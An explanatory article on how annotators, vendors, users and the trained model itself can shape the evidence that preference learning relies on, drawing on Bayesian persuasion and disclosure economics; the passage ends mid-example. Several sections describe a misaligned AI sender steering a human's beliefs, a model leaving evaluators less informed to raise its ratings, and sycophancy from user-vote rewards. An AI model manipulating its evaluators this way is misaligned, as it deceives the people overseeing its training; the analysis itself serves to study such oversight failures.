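# Strategic manipulation of the evidence AI systems use to learn human preferences

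## How AI systems learn preferences, and who controls the evidence

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from evidence about their choices and judgements. Developers of large language models (AI systems that generate text) rely on it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. They collect comparisons, ratings and votes, fit a statistical model to them, and train the language model to produce text that the statistical model scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

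Several parties handle the evidence before it reaches the learner. Annotators, whom a company pays or recruits to judge outputs, supply labels, and data vendors deliver those labels. Users vote on the answers they get. A language model, often the one being trained, writes the answers that annotators and users judge. Some of these parties have a stake in what the system learns. Strategic manipulation means that such a party shapes the evidence to get the outcome it prefers. This need not involve lying. Economists who study persuasion have shown that a party can shift the beliefs of a perfectly rational audience just by choosing what evidence to produce. In their terms, the sender chooses what evidence to produce or show, and the receiver updates its beliefs on that evidence and acts. Here the receiver is usually the preference learner or the developer who built it.

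### One comparison, from prompt to policy

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The student's question is the prompt, and a developer, a hired prompt writer or a user chose it. There are two responses to the prompt. One suggests apologising, explaining and naming a new deadline, while the other suggests saying you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it.

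The responses being compared tend to come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers the stages after a model's initial training on internet text, explains that models differ in their output patterns, so a model learns more reliably from comparisons of its own responses than from comparisons of other models' responses. Lambert adds that there is little public documentation of this.

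An evaluator then usually sees the two responses side by side, with instructions about what to value. They may not see whether the facts are correct or whether the code runs. They label the pair, often on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers commonly reduce this label to a winner and a loser before training. As Lambert points out, the winner is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

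The buyer of the data also decides which comparisons to keep. According to Lambert, a typical vendor contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because their quality is poor. The remaining comparisons go into a dataset, where each entry contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

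The reward model turns those triples into numbers. It is a model trained on comparisons or ratings to predict how much people will like an output, and in practice it is usually a language model with an extra component that returns a single score, r. Most developers fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

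The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the apologetic answer has a reward of 2.1 and the curt one a reward of 1.0, the gap is 1.1, and the formula gives a 75% chance that an evaluator prefers the apology. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change this probability, because the formula uses only the gap. Fitting works in the opposite direction, from evaluators' choices to rewards. If 75 evaluators out of 100 choose the apology, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Over a whole dataset, the developer looks for the reward function that maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

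The Bradley-Terry formula is based on a theory of how people choose. Each evaluator perceives the true reward of each response plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows exactly if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The theory does not account for errors that systematically favour anyone's interests.

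Last, the developer optimises the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule for choosing responses, against the reward model. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy of itself. In the idealised solution, the policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a reward gap of 1.1 makes the odds of the apology over the curt reply about nine times what they were under the reference model. A modest distortion in the reward gap can therefore cause a large distortion in behaviour.

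Many pipelines depart from this route. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It expresses the reward gap between two responses in terms of how much the policy has raised each one's probability over the reference model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and still depends on the comparisons, if anything more heavily, because in its basic form it generates no new responses during training. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three responses, of which evaluators compared only two. A policy can satisfy the DPO objective in this case while assigning probability to the third response, which the reference model never produced.

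Binary user votes record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response instead of a comparison between two, and they usually come from the person who wrote the prompt. With AI feedback, another model does the labelling. In the method called constitutional AI, that model works from a short list of written principles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) observes that the learned preferences then trace back to whatever did the labelling, and no longer to a sample of people. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace preference labels altogether. Preference data still has a use in training reasoning models, however. During the development of DeepSeek-R1, training on checked answers alone produced a model that mixed languages, and the later stages included preference-based training.

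Large developers combine these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to the company's GPT-4o model added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

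### The control points

Five decisions along this route determine what the learner sees.

| Control point | What its holder decides | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which questions come up, and how often | Developer, vendor, annotator, user, or a model that writes synthetic prompts |
| Candidates | Which responses compete | Usually the model in training; sometimes other models or human writers |
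| The evaluator's information | What the evaluator sees and can check | Developer, through the interface and instructions; the model, through what its response includes or leaves out |
| Labels | Which response goes down as better | Annotator, user, AI judge, checking program |
| Submission | Which records enter the training data | Annotator who skips a task, user who does not vote, vendor, developer, automated filter |

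One party can hold several of these roles. A chatbot user, for example, writes the prompt, decides whether to vote on the answer, and supplies the label by voting. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy. Splitting the roles makes multi-turn conversations hard to run, because the person talking to the model is not allowed to choose between its replies.

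The model being trained controls the candidate outputs that the evaluator rates and, through their wording, much of the evaluator's information. This matters even if the model has no wishes of its own, because training that rewards high ratings can favour any output that raises them, including output that does so by leaving the evaluator less well informed.

Developers get most paid labels through vendors and their workers. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. Vendors' interests do not always match their customers'. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which data companies failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. These are ordinary commercial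 disputes and do not prove that labels are biased. Rawat makes the general point for economists that developers elicit feedback through a mechanism in which labellers may be inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated, or selected by the platform's contracting process.

Outsiders can rarely tell who controlled which part of the preference-learning process for a given system. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

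### Noise, false labels and selection

Evidence can mislead a learner even when nobody intends it to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels are judgements people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity. A labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Such errors are noise as long as they don't depend on what somebody wants the learner to conclude. In the earlier example, 75 of the 100 evaluators prefer the apology. If one label in ten flips at random, the expected number of labels favouring the apology drops to 70 and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.85, but the apology still scores higher.

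Noise can also be more harmful. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. Comparison data alone is generally not enough to distinguish the two, and when attention varies between comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model can learn a misleading ranking that more labels will not correct. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models side by side, contained the cyclic component that Xing predicted. It was larger than sampling error, and no single reward score can represent it.

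A false label is a report that differs from what the evaluator judged. If ten of the 25 people who preferred the curt reply say the opposite, the apology's count becomes 85 out of 100 and the gap rises to 1.73. Selection can produce nearly the same result using only true labels. If someone drops twelve of the 25 records in which the curt reply won, the apology has 75 wins out of 88, which is also 85%, and the gap is 1.75. With β at 0.5, either change raises the apology's advantage in the final policy from a factor of nine to more than thirty.

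An auditor could expose the false labels in the first dataset by asking the evaluators again, but every record left in the second would pass that check. Selection can also happen before any labels exist, when someone chooses the prompts, pairs the responses or decides what the evaluator sees.

### What the usual likelihood assumes

The fitting procedure cannot detect any of this by itself because it leaves out part of how the data were produced. The probability that a particular record appears in the data is the product of three factors: the probability that this evaluator received this prompt and pair of responses, the probability that the evaluator reported this winner, and the probability that the record was kept. The standard likelihood includes only the second factor and sets it equal to the Bradley-Terry formula. Omitting the other two is harmless if the choice of pair is unrelated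 to the evaluator's preferences and if keeping the record does not depend on which response won. Using the formula for the second factor is harmless if evaluators report their actual judgments and base them on information that nobody has arranged to influence them. A supplier with a stake in the result has a reason to break each of these conditions.

The choice of pairs can matter even when people label them honestly and no records are removed. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fitting minimises the mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights don't make predictions for those pairs less accurate if some reward function reproduces the true preferences exactly, but otherwise they determine how the errors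 are distributed across pairs.

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how the choice of comparisons can change which response a model ranks highest. Three people each rank responses A, B and C consistently, yet two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can fit all three majorities. If the dataset contains only the first two comparisons, the fitted model ranks A highest and predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two-thirds prefer C. Leaving out a different comparison puts a different response on top.

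Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the conditions in terms of causal inference. Consistency requires that the recorded label be the one the person would really give to that pair, so misreporting violates it. Unconfoundedness requires that prompts and responses be assigned to people independently of their preferences, so steering particular questions to particular judges violates it. Positivity requires that every combination of prompts, responses and people have some chance of appearing, so keeping a topic out of the data violates it. A weaker version of positivity requires this only of the texts' underlying features, since no dataset could cover every possible sentence.

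Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Lay users ask about other things and might well dislike such answers, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes can learn the experts' taste as if everyone shared it. Nobody in this example acts strategically. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend adjusting for the hidden variable, here expertise, which works if the dataset records it and if experts and lay users both have some chance of judging each kind of answer. When someone supplies preference data strategically, the variable to adjust for is what that supplier wants the model to learn, and preference datasets do not ordinarily record that.

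## Bayesian persuasion: what a sender gains by choosing the evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that a sender can sway a perfectly rational receiver, even if she knows exactly what he wants and how he chose what to show. The receiver starts with a prior, the probabilities she holds before seeing the evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to reach a posterior, the probabilities she holds afterwards. The sender can influence her only by choosing which test to run, since he cannot lie to her, pay her or hide a result.

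### The prosecutor and the judge

A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. At exactly one half she has no preference, and the model assumes she convicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

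The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts, and he must by law report every result. He knows no more about the defendant's guilt than the judge does when he makes these choices. Formally, he chooses a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. His best signal always produces an incriminating result if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, it produces an incriminating result with probability 3/7 and an exonerating one with probability 4/7.

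Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get an incriminating result. A judge who sees such a result calculates a 30 in 60 chance of guilt and convicts.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is right 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at any evidence. Out of every 100 defendants, the investigation leads her to convict 60 people she would otherwise have acquitted, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent.

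Two features of this signal explain why the judge gains nothing from it. First, she acquits only when she is certain the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor would lose a conviction whenever a guilty defendant got an exonerating result. Second, when she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If an incriminating result made her any surer of guilt, the prosecutor could have the test incriminate slightly more innocent defendants and she would still convict.

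*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this model to a misaligned AI sender and a human receiver. The human guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and wants as many right as possible, while the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the questions are statistically independent, the AI can repeat the prosecutor's strategy on each one separately, and the human guesses no more accurately than with the prior alone.

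Correlated questions help the human because evidence about one answer is also evidence about others, so the AI cannot tune each belief separately. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI plays optimally, the human gets at most half of the improvement that full information would bring, and at most 3/2 times the prior-only score. The proof uses a scheme that is always available to the AI: it draws a second, fictitious set of answers from the prior and shows the human both sets without revealing which is real. The human then does best by guessing "yes" wherever either set has a "yes", and this already gives the AI enough "yes" guesses to severely limit the human's accuracy. The largest gain they exhibit is a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26, in a six-question case, which is below the 3/2 bound.

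### Beliefs that must average to the prior

Bayes' rule puts one constraint on what a sender can do. The receiver's posteriors, averaged over all the observations she might make, must equal her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayes plausibility. In the courtroom example, the posterior is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior.

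A sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior by choosing the right signal. In that signal, the probability of observation s in state ω is the posterior on ω after s, times the overall probability of s, divided by the prior on ω. For an innocent defendant, the probability of an incriminating result is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. The sender can therefore choose the spread of beliefs that benefits him most before considering which tests or witnesses to use.

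The answer can be read off a graph with the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on that belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 for beliefs of one half or more. If a signal leads the receiver to one of two beliefs, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The concave closure is the lowest concave curve that never goes below the graph, roughly the shape of a string pulled tight over it. Its height at the prior is the most the sender can get from any signal. For the prosecutor, the concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to one half, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

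(The construction is older than the theory. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces it to work that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler did in the 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American negotiating tactics might reveal the contents of the American arsenal.)

How much the sender discloses depends on the shape of the graph. If it curves upwards throughout (is convex), spreading beliefs out always raises his expected payoff, so he does best with full disclosure. If it curves downwards throughout (is concave), any spread lowers his expected payoff, so he reveals nothing. A step is neither convex nor concave, and the sender usually does best with partial disclosure.

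Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the two extremes with a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The politician sets a policy equal to her best estimate of the social optimum, ω. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, a weighted average of the social optimum and a fixed target ω* that lies beyond any policy she could choose. Each loses the squared distance between the policy and their ideal. The study can change only one term in the lobbyist's expected payoff, (2α − 1) times the expected square of the politician's estimate. If α is above one half, he commissions a fully revealing study, and if it is below one half, he commissions no study. His choice depends on how strongly his ideal policy varies with the social optimum, not on how extreme his target is.

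A sender generally benefits from persuasion under two mild conditions. There must be some belief that the sender would want to share if he held it, and small changes in belief around the prior must leave the receiver's choice unchanged. The sender can then create a chance that the receiver takes an action he prefers. The bad news he must sometimes deliver in exchange doesn't hurt him because it doesn't change the receiver's choice, just as the judge was going to acquit anyway. When the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, the second condition holds for almost every prior.

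### A threshold for adopting a behaviour

In this invented example, a designer is deciding which of 90 candidate behaviours to train into a language model, such as opening every answer with a summary. Users want 18 of the 90, so the prior probability m that they want any given one is 0.2. The designer adopts a behaviour only if the posterior probability that users want it is at least t = 0.6. An interested party, such as a vendor who gets a bonus for every behaviour adopted or the team that built the features, designs the user test.

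The party's best test passes every wanted behaviour and just enough unwanted ones to leave the posterior after a pass at exactly t. By Bayes plausibility, a posterior of t can occur with probability at most m/t, so this is the highest adoption rate any test can achieve. Here it is one third. Thirty behaviours pass, 18 wanted and 12 unwanted, which means that one in six unwanted behaviours passes. The party only needs a test that is lenient to the right degree, which it might get by choosing prompts on which weak behaviours look harmless. It can do this without knowing which behaviours users want.

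If the designer raises the threshold to 0.9, the highest adoption rate falls to about 0.22. Of every 100 behaviours, about 22 pass, and about two of those are unwanted. The test now passes only one in 36 of the unwanted behaviours, so a stricter receiver gets a more informative test. Conversely, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when a receiver's preferences move closer to the sender's, the sender may be able to persuade her with less information.

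The designer can gain by committing to a stricter threshold than her own break-even point. Suppose a wanted behaviour brings her 2 points and an unwanted one loses her 3, so that she breaks even at a posterior of 0.6. If she adopts at 0.6, the party's best test gives her 18 × 2 − 12 × 3 = 0 points, the same as adopting nothing. If she can bind herself to adopt only at 0.9, she gets 18 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 30 points, out of the 36 that a perfect test would bring. This rule is hard to keep, because she would still gain by adopting a behaviour with a posterior of 0.7.

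Without a threshold, the party gains nothing on average. Suppose the designer gave each behaviour to a share of users equal to her posterior, and the party's bonus were proportional to that share. The average share would equal the average posterior, which is 0.2 under every possible test. More generally, no choice of evidence raises a sender's average payoff if the receiver's response is linear in her belief and the sender's payoff is linear in that response.

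Optimisation, like a threshold, can make the policy's response to the learner's belief nonlinear. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and, again for illustration, the fitted reward gap equals the log odds of the learner's belief p that users want the first response. With the penalty coefficient β at 1, the optimised policy picks the first response with probability p, and evidence design has no effect on average. With β at 0.5, the policy squares the odds, so a belief of 0.2 gives the first response a probability of only 5.9%. A sender whose evidence moves that belief to either 0 or about 0.71 raises the average probability to 24%, compared with 20% under full disclosure. As β shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the judge's step at one half, and the sender's best average approaches 40%. The sender therefore gains more from shaping the evidence when the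 developer optimises harder against what the learner believes.

### Commitment, the prior and the signal

All these numbers depend on commitment, which means the sender is bound in advance to a signal and to reporting its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give settings where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. A school can publish a grading policy and stick to it.

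The assumption is also weaker than it looks, because the results are the same if the sender chooses the test publicly, sees the outcome privately and may withhold some of it, as long as the receiver can verify whatever the sender claims. A sender with less commitment than that can gain no more, so m/t remains an upper limit.

Some parts of a feedback pipeline resemble a committed signal, such as a written evaluation protocol or a filter that a contract specifies in advance. A language model's weights also fix how it will respond to every prompt until the next update. But the theory requires that the receiver know the signal and that the sender be bound to it, and nobody can work out how a model will respond to every prompt by inspecting its weights.

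A receiver who does not know how the evidence was chosen can do worse than the judge. The designer in the illustration breaks even because she knows that one unwanted behaviour in six will pass. If she believed the test was perfect, the party could pass all 90 behaviours and she would adopt every one. A preference learner that fits the usual likelihood is closer to a designer who trusts the test, since it treats the records as if nobody had selected them, so it can also end up worse off than the judge. Rational receivers cannot lose on average from seeing evidence, and Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

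Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara studied senders and receivers who start from different priors. According to Kamenica, they found that if the receiver's action depends only on her average estimate of the state, the sender almost always gains from designing the signal, even if the receiver's mistaken prior already favours the sender.

A sender who is unsure of the receiver's prior can make the test more convincing than the assumed prior requires. In the illustration, if the designer's prior were 0.18 instead of 0.2, a pass on the original test would raise her belief only to 0.57, too low for her to adopt anything. A test that passes one unwanted behaviour in seven works for both priors, and with a prior of 0.2 it lowers the adoption rate only from 33% to 31%. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) generalises this adjustment by shifting each recommendation towards a belief at which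 following it is strictly best. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a sender who sees only how earlier decision-makers with the same preferences acted. The sender works out which priors could explain those actions and designs the signal for the worst of them.

A sceptical receiver reduces the sender's gain. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) models a receiver who moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior m to the correct posterior, as people sometimes do with algorithmic advice. This raises the threshold the sender's evidence must meet from t to m + (t − m)/α. A designer with α at 0.8 needs evidence that would bring a fully responsive designer to 0.7, and the adoption rate drops from 33% to 29%. With α at 0.5 she adopts only on proof, so the party can do no better than a fully revealing test. Below 0.5 no evidence can persuade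 her to adopt, and she loses the 18 good behaviours along with the bad.

A sender who doesn't know α can learn it by watching the receiver's choices. He loses a little if a test is more convincing than necessary, but if it isn't convincing enough, the receiver doesn't adopt at all. In Pan and colleagues' method, the sender therefore starts with very convincing tests and makes them less convincing in smaller and smaller steps. His total loss over T rounds, compared with a sender who knew α from the start, grows only as fast as log log T, and no method can achieve a slower rate. A receiver who relies on a fixed, secret degree of scepticism should expect a repeat sender to discover it.

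The receiver's own information is a more useful protection. After an incriminating result, the judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so even a small further inquiry would make her better off. Kamenica cites work by Ludmila Matyskova on receivers who can pay for such inquiries. The possibility of an inquiry never helps the sender, but it can leave the receiver better or worse off, because the sender redesigns his signal in response.

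### Receivers that learn from experience

Bayesian persuasion assumes that the receiver computes exact posteriors from a known signal, which machine-learning systems do not usually do. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, relax this assumption by letting the receiver take any action whose expected payoff is within a small tolerance of the best. The sender's highest payoff barely changes if every state has a single best action and every action is the single best one in some state.

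The courtroom meets this condition. If the judge tolerates a loss of 0.03, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, the prosecutor can guard against her least favourable errors by aiming for a posterior just above 0.515 instead of 0.5. He still wins convictions in about 58% of cases. If her errors happened to favour him, he could win about 62%. Small errors of reasoning therefore make the receiver only slightly harder or easier to manipulate.

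The analysis changes when the receiver has to learn from past rounds what each message means and the sender can change his rule for choosing messages over time. Chen and Lin construct a game in which the state is Good or Bad with equal probability, the receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants her to guess wrong. A fully rational receiver guesses wrong half the time, because the sender's best option against her is to send uninformative messages. The learning receiver instead counts how often each state has come with each message, and guesses the state that has most often come with the message she sees.

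The sender attaches message 1 alternately to Good and Bad rounds, starting with a Good one, and sends message 2 in all other rounds. When the counts for message 1 are level, the receiver guesses at random. After the next Good round, Good is ahead by one, so she guesses Good the next time she sees message 1, but the sender has attached it to a Bad round. She is wrong in three quarters of the message 1 rounds, which make up half of all rounds, and wrong half the time in the others. Her overall error rate is 62.5%, worse than if she had tossed a coin. A sender who had to keep to one rule could not raise her error rate much above 50%.

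*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) works out which learning methods are open to this. The sender in its model cannot commit to a rule in advance, and the receiver picks her strategy before seeing his rule for the round. The paper distinguishes two standards of learning, both applied in hindsight. Under the no-regret standard, the receiver could not have done much better on average by giving one fixed response to each message. Under the stricter no-swap-regret standard, she also could not have done much better by switching to some other action whenever she had chosen a particular action after a particular message.

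The sender can get close to the payoff he would have had with commitment against any no-regret learner by using the same signal every round until she has learned what it means. If the learner also has no swap regret, the sender cannot get much more than that payoff over the long run, even if he knows her algorithm and changes his signal every round.

Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights and EXP-3, meet only the weaker standard. They favour the action with the best cumulative record, and Lin and Chen show how a sender can exploit this. In their example, the receiver can bet on state A, bet on state B or play safe. The sender gains if she plays safe in state B and loses as much if she plays safe in state A. For the first half of the game, he reports the state accurately, sending message 1 for A and message 2 for B. Then he swaps the messages, so message 1 comes with B, and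 betting on A soon loses the small lead it had built up after that message. Betting on B after message 1 still has a poor record from the early rounds, so she plays safe in state B and he gains. He averages about one half per round, compared with zero in the classic model.

A reward model that a developer refits to all the comparisons collected so far has a similar weakness, to the extent that old and new records count equally. A supplier could provide accurate labels until the model relied on a certain kind of record, and then change what such records mean. The cap for no-swap-regret learners suggests defending against this by checking separately how well each kind of decision turned out on each kind of evidence. But Lin and Chen's receiver gets enough feedback after each round to judge her choices. The developer of a preference learner often can't check whether users wanted what it inferred,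 because the evidence for that check comes from the same suppliers.

### Choosing the sender's reward

In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, the economist Tadepalli (2022) asked readers of the online forum LessWrong whether Bayesian persuasion could help people learn from persuasive AI. The result about curvature seems to suggest that it could, since an AI whose payoff was convex in our beliefs would choose to disclose everything. Eric Neyman replied that the framework may be the wrong one, because designers choose an AI's reward and can penalise it heavily for refusing to reveal which state the world is in. Neyman thought the larger problem was getting the AI to report the state truthfully, which Bayesian persuasion assumes. He added that listing the possible states in advance would be practically impossible in most cases.

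The theory supports the idea of a penalty. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if the receiver can also commit, and there is an action the sender likes least, the receiver can threaten to take that action whenever the evidence leaves her in any doubt. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium. The designer who commits to a threshold of 0.9 is making a milder version of the same threat.

But a penalty for concealment works only if the designer can detect concealment. After a lenient test, she sees a pass and has a posterior of 0.6, just as she would if the question were hard and no better test existed. If she punishes all remaining doubt, she also punishes an honest sender who has shown all the available evidence. To punish only avoidable doubt, she has to know which tests the sender could have run. For a language model trained on human judgements, evaluators would also have to apply the penalty,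 and they can mark down an omission only if they notice it. Charlie Steiner, who also answered Tadepalli, added that an AI's moves might affect the human judge in ways other than Bayesian updating, and that a reward built on the persuasion game would not cover those effects.

Neyman's objection also applies only when the sender is a model the designers train, because they have some say over its goals. They do not choose what an annotator, a data vendor or a user wants. They can choose which conduct to pay for, but a user may already want the next model to favour a political party, and a vendor's margin may already depend on fast labelling.

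## Withholding true evidence, and what it does to a reward model

Unlike the prosecutor in the courtroom example, who had to report whatever his investigation found, annotators, vendors and users can leave records out. Economists call evidence verifiable when the receiver can check it, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. How much the sender gains by withholding evidence depends on what the receiver concludes from its absence.

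### The unravelling argument

Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. He knows which it is and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 2, so a seller with quality 3 would do better to prove it. Once he does, buyers know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2, and they pay him 1.5. A seller with quality 2 then does better to prove his quality too. Now only a seller with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers pay him 1, the same as if he had proved his quality. Economists call this unravelling.

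*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. He may be vague about the number, but he may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They assume the worst quality consistent with what he has disclosed, so he can do no better than tell them everything. Grossman limits the argument to facts that are easy to state and check, such as a diamond's weight. He excludes facts like a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, because explaining it might take years of medical training.

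Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom acknowledges that this relies on a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both each fact and the claim that the salesman has reported everything he knows. In 1986, Milgrom and the economist John Roberts stressed that the buyer must also know what the seller wants, because otherwise she cannot tell which omissions are suspicious.

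A developer who buys preference data may know how many comparisons it commissioned, which helps with the first requirement. It is much less likely to know which responses a particular annotator or vendor wants to see win.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Company managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. The unravelling argument implies that they should disclose it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why they don't. Economists have taken up one explanation in particular, that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to disclose.

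In the example with three qualities, suppose the seller has evidence only half the time, whatever the quality, and cannot prove that he has none. Buyers who meet a silent seller must allow for both possibilities. If only sellers with proof of quality 1 hide it, then half of all sellers are silent because they have no evidence, with an average quality of 2, and another sixth are silent because they are hiding a 1. The average quality of a silent seller is

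(1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 1) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 1.75

A seller who can prove quality 2 still prefers to prove it, because 2 is more than the 1.75 buyers offer when they see no evidence. A seller with proof of quality 1 gains 0.75 by hiding it, so the unravelling stops there. Sellers who have no evidence lose out, since buyers offer them 1.75 for products worth 2 on average. If sellers have evidence nine times out of ten, the offer to those who show none falls to 1.25. This leaves less to gain from hiding evidence, but the offer falls to 1 only when every seller is sure to have evidence.

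Preference data has many innocent gaps because annotators run out of time, users forget to vote, and software loses records. A developer who sees a gap usually can't tell whether someone judged the pair and withheld the result because they disliked it, or never judged it at all.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence, even when it has no innocent explanation. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment using a simple game in which a sender with private information chose what to disclose to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

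A seller can gain by hiding evidence if buyers are even slightly too trusting. In the original example, where every seller has evidence, if buyers take silence to mean a quality of 1.5 instead of 1, a seller with quality 1 gains half a point each time he says nothing. The finding about feedback is also a problem for preference learning, because the developer may never find out what the missing comparisons would have shown.

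### Private tests and selective disclosure

So far the sender has had to work with whatever evidence he held. A vendor or product team can also choose which tests to run, run several, and show only the results that suit it. The receiver doesn't see which tests were chosen, whereas in the previous section even a sender who could withhold results chose his test publicly.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that the receiver's distrust need not hurt the sender. In its model, chance determines how many experiments the sender can run, and only he learns the number. He designs them, runs them in private, and then discloses whichever outcomes he likes, each with a description of the experiment that produced it. The receiver knows that he may be hiding others, yet there is an equilibrium in which he gets the same payoff as a sender bound by full commitment.

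The result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment and that a "punishing" action exists. A punishing action is one that the receiver would choose under some belief and that the sender never prefers, in any state, to the actions he would induce with commitment. Such an action always exists if the sender's payoff depends on the receiver's action but not on the true state. A vendor who wants a behaviour adopted whether or not users like it has this kind of payoff, and the punishing action is the receiver's refusal to adopt the behaviour.

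Arieli and Stewart's main example is a product that is good or bad with equal probability. The receiver adopts it if she is at least 75% sure it is good. A committed sender can get it adopted two-thirds of the time. Now suppose the sender has a random number of private experiments, which is one with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. His test always passes a good product and passes a bad one with probability 1/5. He runs it as many times as he can and discloses one pass if he gets any.

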